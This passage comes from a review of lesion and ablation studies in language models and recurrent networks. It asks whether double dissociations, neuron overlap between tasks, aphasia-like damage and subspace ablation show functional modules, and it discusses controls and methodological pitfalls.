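Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not logically imply separate modules, but denies that neuropsychology ever depended on that implication. No scientific theory follows logically from its evidence. Researchers argue for separate modules because they think modules explain a pattern better than the alternatives. On this view, Plaut and Shallice's network adds a rival explanation that researchers must consider, but it does not make the dissociation worthless. The neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz took a similar position decades earlier, calling the inference pragmatic but still valuable.

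Chater is more sceptical and holds that double dissociation is not a generally reliable guide to cognitive structure. But he also says that researchers should judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence, which in practice is close to what Davies recommends. They still disagree about how much weight to give a double dissociation before anyone has looked for other explanations. The network examples suggest giving it modest weight, because other explanations are neither rare nor far-fetched.

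Researchers who study artificial networks can also avoid two assumptions that neuropsychologists must make. According to Davies, neuropsychologists assume that healthy people share the same mental architecture, because the two halves of a double dissociation usually come from different patients. They also assume that an injury removes components without creating new ones. An experimenter needs neither assumption, because they can lesion two exact copies of one network and keep the remaining weights frozen. Self-repair can still change what the surviving parts contribute, but it cannot add new parts.

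### The controls that a strong claim needs

Each alternative explanation suggests a control. Together, the controls below would make a much stronger case for a functional module than a double dissociation alone.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove many random sets of parts of equal size | Any lesion of this size could have the same effect |
| Match lesions for severity | One lesion is just heavier |
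| Make the reverse lesion, which should impair the other task | One task is just more fragile |
| Test tasks that played no part in finding the module | The part serves a few particular questions, or many other abilities too |
| Keep the part and remove the rest | The part helps with the function but does not carry it out |
| Repeat with a second ablation method | The replacement value caused the damage |

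Several lesion studies from 2026 show why one of these controls cannot replace another. Cui and colleagues used the activity of language models to predict the brain activity of people listening to *The Little Prince*. Removing the top 1% of weights that mattered across languages made these predictions about 60% less accurate. They also removed random weights to control for the number of weights lost. But the targeted lesion almost destroyed the models' ability to predict text, so general damage to the models may explain the less accurate brain predictions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and call for lesions of several sizes and for comparisons between lesions that do equal general damage.

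Their lesions to weights that mattered mainly for one language are more persuasive. In one model, removing the weights for English, Chinese or French harmed predictions most for native speakers of that language. The model still worked in general, so overall collapse is a less likely explanation. However, the separation was incomplete, because removing the English weights also affected predictions for native French speakers, and vice versa.

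In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed attention heads and larger components from small language models to see whether "reading" and "writing" could fail separately. A model counted as reading a word if it preferred the correct form to a competitor, and as writing the word if it generated that form. To find selective lesions, Saldaña Ulloa subtracted the damage to one ability from the damage to the other, but had to withdraw several claims because of problems with severity and scoring.

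The subtraction failed because the two kinds of damage varied on different scales. If reading damage usually ranges from 0 to 1 and writing damage from 0 to 40, the difference between them is almost entirely writing damage. Three versions of the index had correlations between −0.88 and −0.97 with total lesion size, so the lesions that looked most selective were the largest ones. Replacing the measurements with ranks removed this problem, but with several hundred lesions to compare, chance alone could produce a difference of 0.96 on a scale that ended at 1. That left almost no room for a real lesion to score higher.

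The two abilities were also never independent. For a word of one token, a model that writes the word must have ranked it above every other token, including the competitor. A model that could write the word but not read it was therefore impossible by definition, and half of the double dissociation could never occur. The graded scores had a related fault. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the log-probabilities of the correct word, the competitor and the model's top choice, the scores were

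reading = *a* − *b*, writing = *a* − *c*.

Both scores include the term *a*, so any lesion that lowers *a* lowers them equally. Changes in *a* alone explained 57% of the variation in reading damage and 96% of the variation in writing damage, so the two abilities seemed to fail together largely because of this shared term. No control lesion can correct this. Before making any lesion, an experimenter has to check that each score could fall while the other stays the same.

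Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, applied more of the controls. They set 25% to 100% of the weights in one matrix to zero, in five models of about a billion parameters, and had another language model check the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Lesions to feed-forward blocks produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, compared with 56.8% for attention. Feed-forward lesions also led more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases and wandering off the topic. This difference in symptoms remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, though they acknowledge they could not match functional impact perfectly across all models and layers.

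A second ablation method, which replaced weights with their average instead of zero, gave similar results. This is probably a weak check, because the average weight in such a matrix is usually close to zero. Replacing activity instead of weights would have been a more independent test. The differences were also small. The rate of unclear meaning, for example, was only about 2 percentage points above the average for feed-forward lesions. Attention and feed-forward blocks evidently do somewhat different work, but the results do not show that either is a module for one aspect of language.

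A part can pass the tests for size, severity, reverse lesion and ablation method without computing the function. For example, units that only carry the plus sign could pass all four. A held-out task may reveal this, since the network could still add "seven and five" if other units handle the word "and". If every form of addition needed the plus-sign units, only a test of sufficiency would help, because those units could not produce any correct sums once the adding units were removed.

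The same test would rule out Plaut and Shallice's clean-up loop as a module for concrete words, because information about spelling reaches the loop only through the direct pathway. But keeping only the candidate part is too strict a test for most networks, since even a real addition module needs other parts to deliver the numbers and turn the result into words. Researchers therefore usually leave some shared parts running and, like Shilov and colleagues, check that these fail without the candidate part.

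## Do different abilities of language models rest on different neurons?

Han and colleagues tested the effects of 46 lesions on each of 46 tasks, far more than the two of each needed for a double dissociation, to find out whether abilities are separated in language models as they are in the human brain. Neuroscientists link language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people to four separate brain networks. If language models have a similar division, tasks that use the same network in people should use the same neurons in a model, and removing those neurons should not impair the other kinds of task.

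### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Each task consisted of pairs of closely matched questions with different answers.

| Domain | Tasks | One question | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" → "stand" | "The actress" → "stands" |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 20 | 132 − 129 → 3 | 130 − 129 → 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Rubber duck dropped in a bath → floats | Iron chain dropped in a pool → sinks |
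| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition → joyful | Ali lost the competition → sad |

The six models came from four families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. A task counted for a model only if the model answered both questions correctly in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Han and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons for each task by attribution patching at the last token before the answer. They kept the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

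To compare two tasks with top sets *A* and *B*, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two from different domains. If each task's set has 2,000 neurons, these overlaps correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size would share about two. Even tasks from different domains therefore share many more neurons than expected by chance, partly because the important neurons for every kind of task tend to lie in the same middle and late layers. Only the language tasks also had many in the early layers.

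A clustering algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by their overlap alone. These groups matched the four domains well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

Han and colleagues ablated the top neurons of one task while the model performed another. They used counterfactual ablation, so each ablated neuron received the activity it would have had on the partner question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The difference appeared in all six models. The next table gives the results for each domain, with drops in percentage points.

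| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on the domain's other tasks | Drop on other domains' tasks | Drop when other domains' neurons are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average drop of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs of lesion and task. If the four domains counted equally, the average drop would be about 19 points, still roughly eight times the drop when the lesion and task come from different domains.

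Language is the most clearly separate domain. Ablating the neurons for one language task lowered scores on the other language tasks by about 20 points and on tasks in other domains by less than half a point. Ablating neurons for the other domains hardly affected language. Social reasoning is the least clearly separate. Ablating the neurons for one social task lowered scores on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, and the difference between social and other tasks was not statistically significant in either direction (*p* = 0.074 and 0.146).

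Han and colleagues also give a free-text example. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they did the same to the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but drew the wrong conclusions. The contrast is striking, but it comes from one question and one model.

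### Could similar wording explain the groups?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Physics questions mention objects and materials, and questions about people mention feelings, so neurons that respond to these topics might produce the same four groups even if they play no part in reasoning.

To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the clustering with four measures of question similarity in place of neuron overlap. Groups based on a model trained to measure sentence similarity scored 0.39, and those based on averaged word vectors scored 0.36. Simple word counts scored 0.12, and the vectors that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to words before any processing scored 0.04. All were well below the 0.78 for neuron overlap. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their questions predicted. This remaining effect was much smaller after controlling for the sentence model's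 similarity scores (0.14) than for the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), so similar meaning probably explains part of the overlap but not all.

These controls compare the tasks' questions but not their answers. Attribution at the last token favours neurons that help choose the next word, and many arithmetic and code tasks have numbers as answers. Neurons that merely promote numbers could therefore link these tasks. This is less of a concern for physical reasoning, where the answers include "floats", "dissolves" and "bounces".

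GPT-2 small, used as a different kind of control, answered both questions correctly in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. The last three scores are below chance because the model tended to give the same answer to both questions. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, barely distinguishable from chance. So the same questions and method do not produce four clear groups in every model. However, GPT-2 small is about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six models and differs from them in many ways besides its ability to reason. Earlier training checkpoints of one of the large models would make a closer comparison.

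### How brain-like is the division?

Han and colleagues conclude that the models have the same modular organisation as the brain, and suggest that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems. Their results support the weaker claim that the neurons that most influence an answer differ between kinds of task.

An overlap of 12.9% within a domain means that more than three-quarters of one task's top neurons are missing from another task's top set, even though some of the tasks are almost the same. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with words such as "this" and "these", and most of the arithmetic tasks appear once in digits and once in words. By contrast, the brain's language network responds about equally to sentence structure and word meaning. In these models, a domain seems to consist of partly overlapping sets of neurons rather than a single network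 that serves every task.

Counterfactual ablation also may make the lesions look more selective than they are, because it preserves any activity that is the same for both paired questions. Swapping a plural-marking neuron's activity between "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" changes almost nothing, even if the model depends on that neuron to process the question. On a task about plurals, the same swap replaces the correct signal with the signal for the wrong answer, which can do more damage than removing the information. The method therefore tends to understate damage to other domains and overstate damage to the neuron's own domain.

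Holding the neurons at their average, or at zero, avoids both problems. Han and colleagues tried this in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell below gives the drop on other tasks in the same domain, then the drop on tasks in other domains.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
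| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Other domains lost less than one point with either method, so the selectivity does not depend on counterfactual ablation. But without counterfactual ablation, the losses within each domain shrank to between 1.5 and 8.5 points. When the top physical-reasoning neurons carried no information, the model still did almost as well on other physical-reasoning tasks. These neurons can lead the model to the wrong answer, but it mostly does not need them, perhaps because other neurons have the same function or compensate for their loss.

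Han and colleagues ablated only MLP neurons, not attention heads. They chose the neurons by their activity at the final token, so they could have missed neurons that are active only earlier in the question. They also did not keep one domain's neurons and remove the rest, so they did not test whether any set is sufficient for its domain.

The human data for the comparison with the brain are also incomplete. Han and colleagues acknowledge that neuroscientists have never scanned people doing many of the 46 tasks. They assigned tasks to brain networks according to what those networks are generally thought to do, and describe the assignments as hypotheses. The models also learned from text written by people, so any organisation they share with the brain did not arise fully independently.

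### Why a study of circuits found no single language network

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They compared formal and functional linguistic skills. Formal skills include grammar, word endings and the meanings of words. Functional skills use language for tasks such as recalling facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. In people, the language network supports the formal skills, and other parts of the brain support the functional ones.

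The researchers chose five tasks of each kind and five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task they looked for a circuit, made up of connections between attention heads, MLP blocks and the model's input and output. They ranked the connections with a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, and then added them in order of importance until the circuit could do most of the task by itself. All other connections carried activity from a partner input with a different answer. The measure of success was

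*F* = (*m*_C − *m*_∅) / (*m* − *m*_∅),

where *m* is the intact model's score, *m*_C is the score with only the circuit working normally, and *m*_∅ is the score when every connection carries activity from the partner input. The researchers stopped when *F* reached 0.85. For example, if the intact model scores 4 and the fully altered one scores −4, the circuit has to score at least 2.8. This tests sufficiency, which the lesions by Han and colleagues did not.

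Making a verb agree with its subject took only 0.7% of the connections, while naming the colour of an object in a list took 3%. The median overlap was 15% between two formal tasks, and 11% both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. Some closely related tasks overlapped much more, such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which overlapped by 43%. But when the researchers clustered the tasks by overlap, the groups did not follow the division between formal and functional. For instance, three tasks of grammar and word endings were grouped with a task about comparing years before they were grouped with the other formal tasks.

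This seems to contradict the clear separation of language in the larger study. Much of the disagreement may come from the threshold for including a unit. Han and colleagues repeated their overlap analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons, and the separation shrank as the sets grew.

| Study and units | Share of units selected per task | Overlap, same group | Overlap, different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
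| Han and colleagues, MLP neurons | 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| | 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| | 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| | 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Hanna and colleagues, connections | 0.7% to 3% on average | 15% (formal tasks) | 11% |

With the top 5% of neurons, the larger study's figures are almost the same as those for circuits. Chance explains only a little of this, since two random sets of 5% would overlap by about 2.6%. The few neurons with the strongest effect on an answer are fairly specialised, more so than the many with weaker effects. The lesions followed the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-32B, counterfactual ablation of the top 5% lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and 17 points outside it, so the damage was larger but much less selective. A circuit that has to recover 85% of a model's performance will probably include many of the weaker, shared units.

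The measured overlap between tasks also depends on whether a study compares neurons, connections or whole blocks. A connection between two blocks may carry signals for several tasks, even if different neurons inside the blocks produce them. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit in every model included all the MLP blocks, which they call the MLP backbone. A study of whole MLP blocks would therefore have found complete overlap, even where a study of single neurons finds little. But the backbone does not explain all of the shared connections, since leaving it out at least halved the size of the circuits and lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%.

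The two studies also grouped their tasks differently. Hanna and colleagues put recalling capitals, comparing years and tracking objects into one functional group. Han and colleagues object that this mixes abilities that use different networks in the brain. Their objection explains why the functional tasks had little in common, but not why the formal tasks also had little in common. Model size might matter too, since the largest model in the circuit study was a third the size of the smallest in the other study, but neither team tested this directly.

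The functional circuits may have overlapped with the formal ones because the functional tasks also used sentences, so their circuits might contain the formal ones. Hanna and colleagues tested this in Llama-3 8B with symbolic arithmetic and with repeating the last of four random tokens, neither of which involves sentences. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal circuits by about 9% on average. The arithmetic circuit also did not overlap especially highly with the circuit for comparing years, although both tasks involve formal reasoning.

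A different measure gave stronger evidence for a separate language system. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and calculated *F* again. Circuits for one formal task typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, but only 1% to 5% when one task was formal and the other functional. Clustering the tasks by this measure put all five formal tasks together. The separation was clearer when the researchers built circuits not from connections but from whole components, or from single entries in the components' output vectors.

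Running each circuit on other tasks may be a better comparison than measuring overlap, because overlap counts a connection with a tiny effect the same as one that the task depends on. But even by this measure, a circuit that does at least 85% of its own task does only about 11% of another formal task. Such a circuit is not a module for language in general, although it may contain a small part that several formal tasks use.

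### Do understanding minds and understanding hints share units?

Pragmatics includes understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words, such as when they are being ironic or hinting. This understanding may depend on the same processing as theory of mind, since recognising irony involves working out what the speaker believes.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used localizers to look for shared units. They had GPT-5 write 100 stories for each condition, instead of the ten used earlier, modelled on material from brain-imaging studies. The stories covered false beliefs, irony and deceit, beliefs in economic games, and moral intentions. In 20 models, they selected up to 1% of the units in the residual stream and set them to zero. As a control, they removed the same number of units whose activity differed least between the two kinds of story.

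Across all models and localizers, removing the selected units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than the control lesion did. In the researchers' regression, the lesion had an effect of 0.25 on theory of mind, only 0.06 more than the control, and an effect of 0.30 on pragmatics, only 0.07 more. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from zeroing that many units, whichever they are. When the researchers analysed the localizers separately, only removing the units selected by those based on false beliefs and economic games did clearly more damage than the control lesion. The localizer based on irony and deceit showed no such clear difference, although it should have been the closest to pragmatics.

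The evidence that the lesions spared general language ability is also weak. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no reliable drop on two general language benchmarks, but the plausible range for the effect extended to 0.35, more than the estimated effect on theory of mind. The data did not confirm their prediction that pragmatics would suffer more than general language. Hanna and colleagues raise a further concern about combining localizers with zero ablation. A few units in language models have activity up to 20 times that of others in the same layer, and even slight changes to them can ruin the model's performance. A *t* value divides by a unit's own variation, so it should not favour these units merely because their activity is high, but a lesion that happens to include one could do great damage.

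Removing the selected units harmed entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box, about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. Stories about false beliefs usually require the reader to track where an object is and who saw it move. The shared units may therefore do this tracking rather than represent what anyone thinks.

The argument for integration is compatible with the four domains. People use their theory-of-mind network for at least some pragmatic understanding, so Han and colleagues would presumably count pragmatics as social reasoning and expect the two abilities to share neurons. It is harder to say whether social reasoning is separate from tracking objects, and their 46 tasks do not test this directly.

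### Artificial aphasias

Other studies start with symptoms instead of tasks. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, broken phrases, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. If a language model had separate parts for grammar and meaning, damaging one or the other might produce symptoms that differ in a similar way.

Roll and colleagues, who found small differences between damage to attention and feed-forward blocks, also compared damage to different layers. Lesions in early layers produced relatively more problems with grammar and meaning, while lesions in the later middle layers produced more problems with fluency and word forms. The contrast between attention and feed-forward damage was similar in three families of small models, but larger models were more resistant to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced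 no detectable symptoms, and the researchers had to damage several layers at once to see the contrast.

Roll and colleagues then scored 6,000 speech samples from people with and without aphasia on the same list of symptoms. Some lesions resembled some types of aphasia more than others, but the models' symptoms differed from patients' symptoms in proportion and overall number. They conclude that the symptoms of aphasia reflect how the human brain is organised, and that not every damaged language system would show them.

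*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted search. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Its classes were Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, two milder types of aphasia combined, normal speech, and "model scrambles", the repetitive or garbled text that damaged models often produce but patients do not.

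To find a lesion that caused Broca-like speech, the researchers removed each attention head by itself and ranked the heads by how Broca-like the resulting story was. They then removed more and more heads in that order until the classifier gave Broca's aphasia a probability above one half, and finally restored every head whose removal was not needed for the effect. They repeated this for Wernicke's aphasia and for aphasia of any type.

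The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, story and target, across 11 models. With 101 heads removed, Llama-2-13B began its *Cinderella* story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me.", although it still answered that it knew the story. For the same model and story, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. Over all such pairs, they shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. When removing a head made a story more Broca-like, it usually made the story more Wernicke-like too.

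On new prompts, the lesions also produced the intended type of aphasia in only one of 184 answers. Instead, they impaired performance more generally. On 15 short questions testing comprehension and repetition, the median score fell from 8.5 to 4. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and history, the median drop in the log-probability of the correct answer was 0.89, a fall to about 41% of its original probability.

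This pattern suggests that the search fitted the lesion to a particular story. The search tried many sets of heads and scored each on a single answer, so it could find a combination that made that answer look like Broca's aphasia by chance. The results of restoring heads fit this explanation, because they show that the syndrome depended on a particular combination of missing heads. For most heads, restoring that head alone while the model read the prompt removed the intended syndrome, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambles, a different kind of failure, and only 13% were normal speech.

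Steering worked better on new prompts than lesions did. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* subtracted the model's average activity on healthy speakers' transcripts from its average on patients' transcripts, and added the resulting direction to an intact model. The classifier found the intended syndrome in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. The Broca and Wernicke directions were very similar, with typical cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.90, so most of what they added was common to both kinds of aphasia. A direction taken from patients' speech may also show only that a model can imitate such speech, not that it has a part whose loss would cause it.

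Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) report a closer match with patients in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. They added noise to the weights of one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes images and text, and asked it to name 175 pictures. They compared its answers with those of 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke. Earlier work had compared how often each type of error occurred, but Yang and colleagues asked whether the same pictures caused the same errors in the model and in patients.

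For six of eight types of answer, including correct names and errors of meaning such as "dog" for "cat", the model's rates on individual pictures correlated with the patients' rates at 0.32 to 0.50. The correlations were only 0.11 for real words that sounded like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat", and 0.08 for invented words unrelated to the right one. The researchers had expected these two exceptions because people assemble a word from its sounds, while the model selects pieces of written text. Their explanation is plausible, but the prediction was not entirely new, since they had already found in earlier work that the model rarely confused words that sound alike.

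The correlations may partly reflect how hard the pictures are. An uncommon object with an uncommon name is likely to be difficult for both a patient and a damaged model, even if the two have little else in common. The match was strongest when the noise affected layer 22 of 40, but it was applied to randomly chosen units in that layer, so the experiment could not show whether errors of meaning come from a separate set of neurons.

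## Are modules made of neurons or of directions in activity?

Most of the lesions described so far removed whole neurons, attention heads or weights. This approach assumes that different modules use different neurons. Two modules could instead use different directions in the activity of the same neurons. Every neuron would then be part of both modules, and removing any group of neurons would damage both, even if their functions were separate.

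### Two functions on tilted axes

A point on a graph can represent the activity of two neurons, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis, neuron 2 on the vertical axis, and zero meaning no signal. Suppose a network uses these neurons for both addition and translation. Addition moves the point up and to the right, for example to (3, 4). Translation moves it up and to the left, to (−4, 3). Both neurons respond strongly to both tasks, so an experimenter who recorded them would see no specialisation.

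Later layers compute the addition signal as 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2, which gives 5 at (3, 4) and 0 at (−4, 3). They compute the translation signal as −0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2, which gives 0 at (3, 4) and 5 at (−4, 3). Zeroing neuron 1 turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). The addition signal falls from 5 to 3.2, and the translation signal rises from 0 to 2.4 although the task involves no translation. Zeroing neuron 2 similarly disrupts both signals.

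However, the two signals move the point along lines at right angles to each other. Rotating the axes by about 53 degrees aligns them with these lines. Removing the activity along the addition line then sends (3, 4) to (0, 0) and leaves (−4, 3) unchanged. The two functions are therefore fully separable, although lesioning either neuron would not show this.

### Clusters of units in multitask networks

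The question arose in networks far smaller than language models. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained single recurrent networks on many short laboratory tasks in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019). To find out whether a unit served one task or several, they compared how much its activity varied during each:

FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B).

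Var_A is the variance of the unit's activity across trials of task A, and Var_B is the same for task B. The fractional task variance is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both.

The result depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. With softplus, log(1 + eˣ), whose output is always positive, the units formed clusters that each served particular tasks, and lesioning a cluster affected some tasks more than others. With tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, the units formed no such clusters. The 2019 study therefore suggested that it might be better to analyse tanh networks through the combined activity of all their units.

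Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) took that approach in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. A dynamical motif is a pattern in how the hidden state changes over time, such as settling at one of several stable points, and several tasks can reuse it. Driscoll and colleagues proposed that networks without clusters still have functional structure that does not correspond to single units.

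### Reordering, rotating and stretching

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this proposal with ablation. They apply a matrix *Q* to a layer's activity *h* and divide the result into three blocks,

*Qh* = [*z*_A, *z*_B, *z*_rest],

where *z*_A should carry function A, *z*_B function B, and *z*_rest everything else. Each block corresponds to a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the original activity. The modularity they find depends on what *Q* may do, and they allow three levels of freedom.

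- **Permutation** only reorders the neurons, so each neuron belongs to one block.
- **Rotation** turns the axes but keeps them at right angles, as in the drawing.
- **A bounded linear map** can also stretch the space and use axes that are not at right angles. Its condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest, has an upper limit.

The two-neuron drawing can also show why the last level helps. Suppose addition moves the point along (1, 0) and translation moves it along (0.6, 0.8), 53 degrees away. If each signal is 5, the activity is (5, 0) + (3, 4) = (8, 4). Zeroing the component along (1, 0) removes addition but also part of the translation signal, leaving (0, 4). A linear map can separate the two, computing the addition signal as neuron 1 − 0.75 × neuron 2 and the translation signal as 1.25 × neuron 2. Setting the addition signal to zero and mapping back gives (3, 4),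 the whole translation signal.

The closer the two directions are, the more the map has to stretch the space to separate them. The limit on the condition number is meant to keep it from separating functions that have almost the same direction.

To test a division, Saha and colleagues applied *Q* at every time step, set one block to zero, mapped the activity back and let the network continue. They summarised the damage with a double dissociation index,

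DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0).

The two selective drops, Δˢᵉˡ, are the losses of accuracy on the tasks that the lesions target, and the two collateral drops, Δᶜᵒˡ, are the losses on the tasks they should spare. The index is the smaller selective drop minus the larger collateral drop, so one lesion with a large selective drop cannot make up for a poor one.

For example, in one of their experiments, the networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal indicated which of the two to judge. These are average accuracies over ten tanh networks.

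| Subspace removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6 points. The formula gives 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278 for these averages. The index runs up to 1, but each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50% and even a perfect pair of lesions would only reach about 0.37. Only the linear map produced this separation. With units and rotations, the index stayed near zero for every subspace size Saha and colleagues tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions out of 256.

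The main experiment used networks with 256 units, trained on 11 tasks. The two tasks chosen for comparison had no computation in common. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. A unit counted as specialised for one task if its activity varied at least three times as much in that task as in the other. By the measure from 2019, 74% of the softplus units were specialised, but only 30% of the tanh units were.

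| Division | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of whole units to the two tasks raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Because the index cannot go below zero, the score of 0.00 means that the lesions harmed the task they should have spared at least as much as the weaker lesion harmed its target, not that removing units had no effect.

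A response counted as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the right direction, so random responses would be correct a fifth of the time. Reducing accuracy on one task from 95% to chance without affecting the other would give an index of about 0.75. The softplus network's index is close to that. The tanh network's is about three-fifths of it, so its two tasks are partly separable along directions, but less cleanly than the softplus network's.

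### Did the fitting create the separation?

The researchers found the subspaces in these experiments by running an optimisation procedure that used both tasks to search a 256-dimensional space. A search this flexible might produce a dissociation in almost any network.

The training objective rewarded each block for carrying enough information for a simple linear readout to give its own task's answers, and did not directly reward dissociation. But every 100 rounds of training, Saha and colleagues measured how much the lesions reduced accuracy on their target tasks, and they kept the version that scored best. They therefore used the ablation effect to help choose the subspaces as well as to test them. The figures for the linear map are also the highest among the subspace sizes and condition-number limits they tried. The final test used 500 new trials per task, which guards against subspaces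 that fit only the old trials, but the index probably still overstates what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve.

In the networks that judged motion and colour, the fitted maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps fitted after the correct answers had been shuffled. Flexibility alone therefore does not explain the fitted maps' index. These controls are fairly easy to pass, though, because a random part of the activity, or one fitted to meaningless answers, will probably matter little to either task.

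A harder control used two pairs of real tasks that share their computation. In one pair, the network compared two stimuli with or without a delay. In the other, it made the same comparison with or without a second pair of stimuli to ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never rose above 0.052 for either pair in either type of network. The procedure can therefore correctly give a negative result when tasks share their computation.

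The networks could still have modules for the shared tasks despite these low values. Comparing after a delay requires the same abilities as comparing immediately, plus memory. A network with two perfect modules, one for comparing and one for remembering, would still score close to zero, because damage to the first should harm both tasks and damage to the second should harm only the delayed one. Detecting these modules would require calculating the index between a task that needs only comparison and one that needs only memory, and these tasks include no such pair.

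Saha and colleagues also show why a fitted readout cannot replace a lesion. An older method finds the single direction that best predicts each kind of evidence. In the motion and colour networks, these directions accounted for about 77% of the variation in motion strength and 76% for colour, and they were almost at right angles. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks' state contained the information along these directions, but the networks did not depend on them, just as a localizer can select neurons that no later unit uses.

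It remains unclear whether the subspaces perform the computations for their tasks. In the 11-task networks, a separate input specifies which task to perform. Removing a subspace that contained the cue for "respond in the opposite direction" could ruin performance on that task even if the calculation took place elsewhere. Similarly, motion and colour enter their networks through different input weights, which could give the two signals different directions before any decision begins. Running the network with only one subspace and the shared remainder would be a better test than a fitted readout, because the network would have to use its own connections to produce the answer. The shared remainder does matter, since removing it lowered performance on both the motion and the colour task by about 15 points.

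### What retrieval shows in vision and language models

The paper's abstract states that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, dissociate under subspace ablation. The experiments behind this claim tested retrieval, which means looking up which other inputs have the most similar activity within a subspace. They did not remove anything while a model performed a task.

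For the vision models, Saha and colleagues redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. They trained *Q* so that versions of the same photograph had similar activity in one block (the content subspace), and images in the same style had similar activity in the other (the style subspace). They tested it on 10,000 images made from new photographs and styles. For each image, they counted how many of its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace shared its style, and compared the two counts.

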